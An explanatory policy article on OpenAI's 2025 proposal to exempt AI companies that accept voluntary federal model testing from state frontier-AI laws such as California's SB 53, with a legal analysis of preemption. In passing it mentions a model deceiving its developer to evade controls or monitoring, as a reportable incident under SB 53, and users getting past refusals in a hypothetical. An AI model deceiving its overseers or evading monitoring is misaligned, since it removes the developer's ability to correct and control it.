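# Voluntary federal AI testing in exchange for preemption of state AI laws

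## Background: federal testing, state AI laws and preemption

Voluntary federal testing in exchange for preemption is a proposed US policy under which companies that let a federal institute test their most capable AI models would be exempt from some or all state laws on those models. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. OpenAI proposed the exchange in March 2025. Supporters think it would give the government access and expertise that no state has, while opponents think it would protect companies from binding rules. A third group would preempt state law only if Congress replaced it with binding federal duties, and by late 2026 most of the debate had shifted to what those duties should be.

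The proposal links federal AI testing with state AI laws, which developed separately. A federal body tests unreleased models but cannot order companies to do anything. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind AI companies, none of which gives state officials models to test.

### The federal testing institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was created as a result of a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Congress did not create the institute by statute, so a later administration could change its name and purpose by announcement.

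On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the institute to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

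That mandate gives the institute no power over companies. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot stop or delay a release. At a Washington reception where he presented the new center, Lutnick described it as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

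The institute is also small and has had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reported in November 2026 that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lasted four days as director in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

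Control of the institute has meanwhile shifted toward the White House. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. In that report, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

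*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October the institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly all of the debate over preemption took place while it was still called CAISI.

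### What a testing agreement contains, and who has signed

A testing agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court. It mainly covers pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. NIST describes how this works in its May 5, 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

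The developer gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model. It often supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Specialists from elsewhere in government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in Lutnick's 2025 instructions. After release, the institute may test the model again, and the two sides may do research together.

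The company decides how to respond to the test results. In its release, NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to hold back a model that does badly or to publish the findings.

Five developers are known to have signed:

- OpenAI and Anthropic reached their agreements in August 2024, under Biden, a date given in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities.
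- Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the last holdout among the major American developers. The episode shows the limits of a voluntary system, since officials could ask to see Meta's models but could not require the company to submit them.

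Two other voluntary arrangements are easy to confuse with these agreements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to share models with the government for security assessment before release. The White House finished it in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Meta's signature on the accord is not a testing agreement with the institute.

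### The state frontier laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to fully shut down a model, have yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The state laws that followed it rely mainly on disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are structured similarly but have different deadlines and penalties.

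All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. They reserve the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, a category that also depends on revenue. In California and New York, the revenue threshold is $500 million a year. The laws target "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

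A large developer's main obligation is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with a draft federal bill that closely tracks them, a framework usually covers the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the precautions that then apply, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), internal governance, and how the company decides whether to use or release a model. The company chooses its own thresholds and precautions but must follow them once published. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, stating its intended uses and restrictions and summarizing any risk assessment.

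Developers must report incidents to the state. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Under SB 53, such incidents include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls or monitoring, if this markedly raises catastrophic risk, even when no one is injured.

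California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. Developers there must tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum lists no equivalent for New York. It says New York and Illinois require large developers to keep up-to-date filings with state agencies about their ownership and business.

Only Illinois requires independent audits. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the first due in 2028. The auditors are private third parties, and the state has not created a system to license or supervise them.

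| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
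| Independent audits | No | No | Annual |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which surveys American state laws as a comparison for Chinese regulators, gives the signing and starting dates for California's law and the signing date for New York's. The trade publication The Paypers reported New York's starting date and first-violation penalty in November 2026, when the state had already opened registration for large developers. As of early December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force, and it took effect less than a year ago.

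### Kinds of preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Displacing a state law therefore requires some form of federal law, not just a president's wish. Zhang and colleagues write that preempting state AI laws generally takes an act of Congress, despite an executive order of December 2025.

Courts classify preemption by how federal law displaces state law. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars certain state laws in the statute itself. For example, the federal law on cigarette labels prescribes the health warning on a packet and forbids states to require a different one.

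Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, even if the statute has no sentence preempting state law. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a Burbank, California, ban on nighttime jet takeoffs from the local airport because federal control of aircraft noise left no room for local limits.

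Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both a federal law and a state law at once. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court gave a hypothetical example in which federal rules barred the sale of any avocado with more than 7 percent oil, while California barred any with less than 8 percent. No grower could lawfully sell an avocado in California, so the state rule would have to give way. Courts also find a conflict when obeying both laws is possible but the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. This second kind of conflict is harder to predict because it depends on how a judge reads Congress's purpose.

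Preemption laws also differ in whether states may exceed the federal standard. Ceiling preemption makes the federal standard the only one permitted, as with the cigarette warning. Floor preemption sets a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. If Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report incidents, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour rule, while a floor would let New York keep it.

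The most important distinction for OpenAI's proposal is between unconditional and conditional preemption. Unconditional preemption frees every company from the state law, whether or not it takes part in testing. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1, would have required nothing of developers in return. Conditional preemption frees only the companies that meet a federal condition, such as joining a testing program. If the condition in June 2026 had been signing an agreement with the institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have been exempt from SB 53, but Meta would still have had to comply.

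## What OpenAI offered and asked for in March 2025

OpenAI made its offer in response to a government consultation. In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in the AI Action Plan that President Donald Trump had ordered the month before. The office received 10,068 valid responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the page where NITRD, a federal computing-research program, posted them.

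OpenAI (2025) submitted a 15-page document on March 13, two days before the deadline, in the name of Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. The proposal on testing and state law comes first, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", and fills little more than a page. Most of the document is about export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

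### The two sides of the exchange

OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies, open to both large companies and start-ups. The Commerce Department would oversee it in coordination with the White House's AI czar, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" (the institute's name at the time).

The government would mainly gain information. Federal agencies would set up model-testing facilities on their own secure premises to stay informed about AI's risks and about capabilities that could serve the national interest. They would compare American systems with those of competitors and adversaries, and examine foreign models for back doors or malign influence. They would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against their national security risks.

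The list of benefits for companies is longer:

- a single "front door" to the federal government, giving access to expertise from all the agencies that deal with national security and economic competitiveness
- tools and classified intelligence about threats, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Chinese economic espionage
- an easier path to government contracts, including national security work
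- strong protection for any company information they share
- fewer barriers to their own internal work on national security subjects
- liability protections, including preemption of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security"

Start-ups would also get a "sandbox", which usually means a setting where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. OpenAI did not define the term.

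Preemption is the one benefit that OpenAI said the administration could not grant by itself. OpenAI wrote in a footnote, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." It was therefore asking the White House to support legislation. The National Law Review later wrote that this footnote "carries significant weight", because OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the limits of preemption before the administration tried to act against state laws by executive order.

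Much of the rest needed no new law. Lutnick's June 2025 instructions to the institute met several of OpenAI's requests less than three months after the submission, but the state laws remained in effect.

OpenAI also already had a testing agreement with the institute and had received no relief from state law in return. Preemption could still give OpenAI a reason to stay in the agreement and attract companies that had not yet signed one.

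Lehane described preemption as a reward of this kind. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that part of the incentive for working with the institute should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He added that state rules would be nowhere near as good as what the federal government could provide.

### The complaint and the remedy

OpenAI described the relief it wanted in two ways. In the opening paragraph of its proposal, it proposed relief for companies from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. In the final item on its list, it proposed preempting only state rules on frontier model security and gave California's SB 1047 as the sole example.

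The two versions differ greatly. Bloomberg Government used the wider one in *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), writing that federal preemption could eliminate all of the pending bills "instantly". The narrower version better reflects the request because it appears where OpenAI specified what participating companies would get.

State legislators were introducing an unusual number of AI bills. The government relations firm MultiState had counted 893 AI-related bills in 48 states less than 80 days into 2025, compared with 734 in all of 2024, according to *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025), an article in The Verge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Nguyen he could name no other policy area in which legislators had introduced 800 bills within 70 days.

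However, few of the subjects Nguyen listed concern frontier model security. Some bills dealt with political deception, others with AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and others with AI tools that manage utilities during natural disasters. One encouraged schools to use AI to search their libraries for objectionable content. A company that sells image generators would have faced the same state rules on intimate images whether or not it joined OpenAI's partnership.

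The only law OpenAI named, California's SB 1047, was a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed about six months earlier. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 while it was before the legislature. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California, and that AI regulation belonged with the federal government, according to *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*, in The Verge. With its preemption request, OpenAI took the same position to the federal government, in anticipation of whatever California passed next. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose report eventually informed SB 53, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

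OpenAI wrote that preemption would let "AI companies of all sizes" work without the uncertainty that some state liability regimes create. But SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up. A small company that builds a hiring tool on top of someone else's model has good reason to worry about 50 different state laws on hiring, but preempting frontier security rules would not remove those laws.

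OpenAI also argued in its submission that the cost of complying with state laws falls on American companies and not on their Chinese competitors, because states can enforce those laws more easily against American companies. It added that some state proposals followed the European Union's regulation of AI. The point about enforcement is plausible for a Chinese company that has no American offices and whose models anyone can download. Its importance depends on the cost of compliance, which OpenAI did not estimate.

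### What the proposal leaves out

A company would have to take part in the partnership to receive preemption, but OpenAI did not define taking part. The proposal mentions testing facilities but does not specify which models a company must submit, whether it must submit them before release, or whether testers would get a version with the safeguards removed. The wording would allow a developer to submit its newest model months before launch, or last year's model after millions of people had used it.

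The proposal also does not make preemption depend on meeting any standard, although the government would coordinate the development of standards for evaluating and safeguarding models. It includes no consequence for a bad result, so the company would not have to fix the problem, delay the release or accept closer supervision, and it would keep its protection from state law.

The proposal's only passage relevant to publication promises strong protections for information that companies share. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous. But the proposal doesn't provide for a public summary or for notifying state officials, who would have given up their own rules.

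The proposal also sets no terms for leaving. Because the partnership is voluntary, a company could presumably withdraw and become subject to state law again, but OpenAI did not say so. It also did not say what would happen to a company that formally remained a member while giving testers less and less access. Unless someone has the power to declare that a company has stopped taking part, the condition attached to preemption has little force.

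It is also unclear how far the "liability protections" would extend. OpenAI asked for protections "including" preemption of state frontier security rules, which implies that preemption is only part of them. They might cover only penalties under a statute like SB 1047, or they might also cover lawsuits by people a model has harmed, which would give companies far more protection.

OpenAI described the companies' benefits more precisely than their obligations, which determine what the government would get in exchange for preempting state law. The proposal was only one page of a consultation response, and a bill would have had to settle such details. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made a similar criticism of the framework OpenAI published in June 2026, by which time the company supported binding federal duties. The institute found that the framework specified preemption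 "far more fully" than the measurement methods and thresholds it relied on.

The lack of any federal rules puzzled even Dean Ball, a critic of state regulation who was then at the libertarian Mercatus Center. He told Nguyen that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit, as someone who's thought about this issue a lot". Nguyen explained that preemption is common in American law, but OpenAI had included no national framework to replace the state laws. Congress had not passed one either, and a bipartisan bill to establish the institute in law had failed. OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment.

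Lehane compared state rules with a better federal alternative, but the alternative in the submission was a set of services and tests, with no rules for companies to follow, which weakens his explanation. Ball later became the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan and by August 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Between those two roles, he published his own preemption proposal, *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

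### A hazard found shortly before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to release a new model in ten days. Its testers discover that the model can help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen, and that users can get past its refusals with modest effort. The company has announced the launch date, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

In the first case, Congress has enacted OpenAI's offer as written and the developer has joined. The developer does not have to tell the institute what its own testers found. If the institute has the model, its staff may find the problem themselves. They may also be able to help, because they can consult government biologists and classified intelligence about who is trying to build such weapons. They can recommend stronger safeguards, but the company can still launch the model on schedule and unchanged. Whether or not it takes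 the advice, it keeps its exemption from state law and does not have to tell the public about the finding.

The company may still hold back to protect its reputation or its government contracts, or because its managers don't want to release something so dangerous. Whether it should also fear lawsuits depends on how far the undefined liability protections go.

If there were no preemption and the developer were subject to California's SB 53, it would have to follow its own published safety framework. It would have to take the precautions it promised if the finding crossed one of the framework's thresholds. If the framework committed it to holding back such a model until the safeguards worked, launching in ten days with weak safeguards would break the law. An employee who believed that managers were ignoring the danger could report it with legal protection.

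SB 53 also has gaps in this case. The pathogen finding came from a test and nobody has been hurt, so it is not a "critical safety incident" and the company does not have to file an incident report with the state. California might not learn of the problem until the transparency report comes out on launch day. No state official can order a delay, and a developer that had set its thresholds high enough could release the model lawfully. A $1 million penalty may also be too small to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from breaking the law to beat a competitor to market.

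SB 53 adds a commitment that the company cannot drop ten days before a launch because it has become inconvenient, and the institute provides a second set of testers, who might have found the hazard if the company had missed it. A developer can have both at once, as OpenAI has since SB 53 took effect. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, joining the federal tests would have removed the state duties.

### What other companies asked for

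Several other companies and industry groups raised testing or preemption in the same consultation, but none of those described here proposed making relief from state law depend on taking part in tests.

Google wanted both federal testing and preemption, but did not make one a condition of the other. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated the same day as OpenAI's submission, asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, calling this "properly a federal prerogative." It also asked for a unified national framework focused on national security, but did not specify what the framework would contain. Preemption would have covered every developer, whether or not it shared a model with anyone.

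Google urged the government to build the ability to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has expertise that companies lack, such as weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. Under Google's proposal, the Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary evaluations and help a private evaluation industry develop.

Google proposed a "test once, run everywhere" international norm, under which a company's home government would carry out narrow, rigorous assessments that other countries agreed to accept. A developer that cooperated with the U.S. government would avoid separate government tests abroad. This would give developers a reason to take part without displacing any American law. The scheme would work only if other governments trusted the American tests, so it would also give the institute a reason to make them credible.

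Google stated its position on liability more clearly than OpenAI did, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column comparing the submissions, concluded that Google did not want to be held responsible if someone used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google also opposed disclosure mandates that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections. It preferred the model cards and technical reports that developers customarily publish.

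In its March 6 submission, Anthropic (2025) asked for more federal testing and did not mention preemption or state AI laws. It wanted the administration to preserve the institute and build on the agreements companies had already signed. Under its proposal, NIST would work with intelligence and defense agencies to develop national security evaluations and a protocol for applying them systematically. It said the government would need its own team of specialists and access to classified computing facilities.

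Anthropic was also willing to consider compulsory tests. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. The government would first need the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. In this argument, voluntary testing comes first and its results could justify a binding rule, whereas in OpenAI's proposal, joining the voluntary program would exempt a company from binding rules.

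To show why the capacity was urgently needed, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved to a concerning degree at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes confirmed it. Anthropic also tested R1, a free online model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Platformer remarked that Anthropic presented AI risks in the language of national security to suit an administration that disliked talk of safety. That framing does not weaken the findings, which bear directly on what a federal tester could do.

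Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wanted every level of government to regulate models less. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that the federal government must lead in regulating a national market for AI models, while states should police harmful conduct within their borders. They wanted governments to regulate harms and leave model development alone, so a state could prosecute someone who used AI to commit fraud but could not require a developer to write a safety framework. They argued that reporting duties hurt start-ups most because some have no lawyer on staff.

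Their summary includes no government testing of frontier models. They proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. Evaluation would thus be a service to developers, and the government would learn the results only if developers chose to share them.

Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports two further requests. IBM wanted the administration to work with Congress on legislation to preempt state AI laws. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, proposed a moratorium on state legislation about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Companies would not have had to do anything in return, and the moratorium would have continued indefinitely if the federal government never adopted standards.

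## The legal routes by which federal testing could displace state law

OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that only Congress could grant the preemption it wanted. Congress could make preemption conditional on federal testing, or it could block state AI laws without requiring anything of developers, as the House of Representatives voted to do in May 2025. President Trump has since tried to weaken state laws by executive order, and OpenAI has asked California to treat cooperation with federal testers as compliance with the state's own rules. None of these efforts has yet exempted a company from a state frontier AI law in return for letting the federal government test its models.

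### An act of Congress that rewards testing

Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce covers the development and sale of AI models, so Congress could bar states from enforcing certain duties against any developer that holds a current federal certificate of participation. For this to work, Congress would have to settle several matters that OpenAI left open.

Congress would have to decide who issues the certificate. The testing institute is the obvious candidate, but no statute establishes it, and the administration has already renamed it twice. Congress would have to establish it in law or assign certification to an official such as the Secretary of Commerce. It would also have to define what counts as taking part in testing.

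Congress would also have to choose which state duties to preempt. A federal test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons overlaps with the risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires, but not with the law's whistleblower protections. Suppose a certified company fires an engineer for telling California's attorney general that the company had ignored its own safety framework. If Congress had preempted only state duties to assess and publish catastrophic risks, state law would still protect the engineer. If Congress had used OpenAI's phrase and preempted rules that "focus on frontier model security", the company could argue that the whistleblower protections were preempted too, and a judge would have to decide what Congress meant.

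A certificate could exempt a company from state law for a year, cover a single model, or last until the agency withdrew it. Congress would need to say whether a state could later penalize a company for something it did while certified. Otherwise, a developer that left the program in March might face a California penalty for failing to publish a framework in January, when its certificate exempted it from doing so.

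Opponents could challenge such a statute for giving too much power to the certifying agency. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate decisions if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and it has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. It applied the same lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A statute would probably survive if it told the Secretary to certify developers that give testers timely access to their most capable unreleased models, but it would be at greater risk if it let the Secretary certify any developer he chose.

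The Constitution also limits the authority that private testing firms could hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court refused to let a majority of coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to help run a subsidy fund because the company answered to the federal agency. Private firms could therefore test models and advise on certificates, as long as a federal official decided whether to issue them.

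Due process matters most when the agency wants to withdraw a certificate. If the statute allows withdrawal only on listed grounds, a court would probably treat the certificate as property, and the Fifth Amendment would entitle the company to notice and a chance to respond. Some of the evidence might be classified, since the institute can test models in classified settings. A federal appeals court dealt with classified evidence in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), after President Barack Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site. The court held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it.

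These protections could weaken the testing condition. If a developer stopped giving the government access in June and its hearing took place in November, it might remain exempt from state law for those five months. Congress could prevent that by letting the agency suspend a certificate immediately and hold the hearing soon afterward.

States would have weaker procedural rights than companies because the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state is not a "person" under the Due Process Clause. If California thought the Secretary had certified a company that barely cooperated, it would have to use the general law for challenging agency decisions, unless Congress gave states a specific right to object.

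### Preemption with no testing condition

Congress came closest to displacing state AI laws in the spring of 2025, when it considered the ten-year moratorium. The House passed it in May as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its exceptions included laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like other technology, and criminal laws.

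This was much broader than OpenAI's request for relief from frontier security rules. It would have covered state laws on hiring software as well as any on catastrophic risk. SB 53, which California passed later that year, would have been unenforceable until 2035.

Republicans had to redesign the moratorium because they were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, turned it into a funding condition, under which states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him that had exceptions for child safety and for people's control over their own likeness, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment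 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to preemption in principle, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Still, resistance was broad and crossed party lines. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, counts 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of them, although the state's governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium. House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, but failed to get preemption into the final text.

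A moratorium with no federal rules behind it also carries some constitutional risk. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress had given orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private parties. Defenders of a moratorium could point to the law that deregulated airlines, which the Court said in *Murphy* may bar state regulation because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules. Congress could give AI developers a similar right, and the moratorium would be easier to defend if that right came with federal duties.

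### What the president can do without Congress

A testing agreement cannot override a state statute. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a rule that Congress has authorized can do that. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned President George W. Bush's directive that state courts comply with an International Court of Justice ruling by reconsidering the cases of certain foreign prisoners. The Supreme Court held that the directive did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him the power to issue it.

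The best precedent for the opposite view is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe during the Nazi era, while the president had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims on such policies by other means. The Court held, five to four, that the California law was preempted. But it relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs, and an agreement between the Commerce Department and an American AI company has no comparable basis for displacing state law.

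On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that tried other ways of limiting state AI laws. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said his administration had to check the most onerous state laws until Congress passed one. He gave the following instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
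- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce was also to make states on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
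- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models change "truthful outputs".

The order does not mention the testing institute and offers companies no benefit for submitting a model for testing. In that respect, it resembles the moratorium more than OpenAI's exchange.

The executive order's carve-outs are narrower than some summaries suggest. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm alert, describes child safety protections as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". But the order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI apply only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. They do not limit the task force, which could sue over a state child safety law.

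Each of the order's tools has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law regulates business beyond the state's borders, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban pork from pigs kept in cramped pens even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. The FCC and FTC can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given them, and Congress wrote their statutes for communications and commercial deception, well before frontier AI existed. Conditions on grants also need a basis in statute, which Trump recognized by denying broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

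SB 53 might be more vulnerable under the First Amendment, because it requires companies to publish information about their own judgments. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel unconstitutional disclosures. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it publish its view of catastrophic risk. California could reply that a company's plan for preventing mass deaths is closer to ordinary product safety information than to an opinion on a political controversy.

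### What came of the December 2025 order

Attorney General Pam Bondi established the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The law firm explained that the task force had filed no lawsuits at first partly because Commerce was supposed to identify targets for it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce's list of onerous laws, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all more than a month late. The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90 days to open a proceeding would begin only when Commerce published its list.

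On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", which applied to AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side later that month, without waiting for the list. It argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the move as the administration's first litigation to limit state power over AI.

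Enforcement soon stopped, but no court had found the law invalid. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because the legislature might replace the law before it took effect. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The legislature later passed SB 26-189, which removed many of the disputed provisions and, according to EPIC, may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. Federal pressure may have helped, but Colorado was already reconsidering its law, so the case is weak evidence of what the task force can achieve in court.

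It is an even weaker precedent for frontier laws. SB 53 does not require developers to equalize outcomes between groups, so the equal protection argument does not obviously apply to it. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. A judge was considering an injunction at the time of the report. Minnesota's law also covers a particular harmful use, not the testing or security of frontier models.

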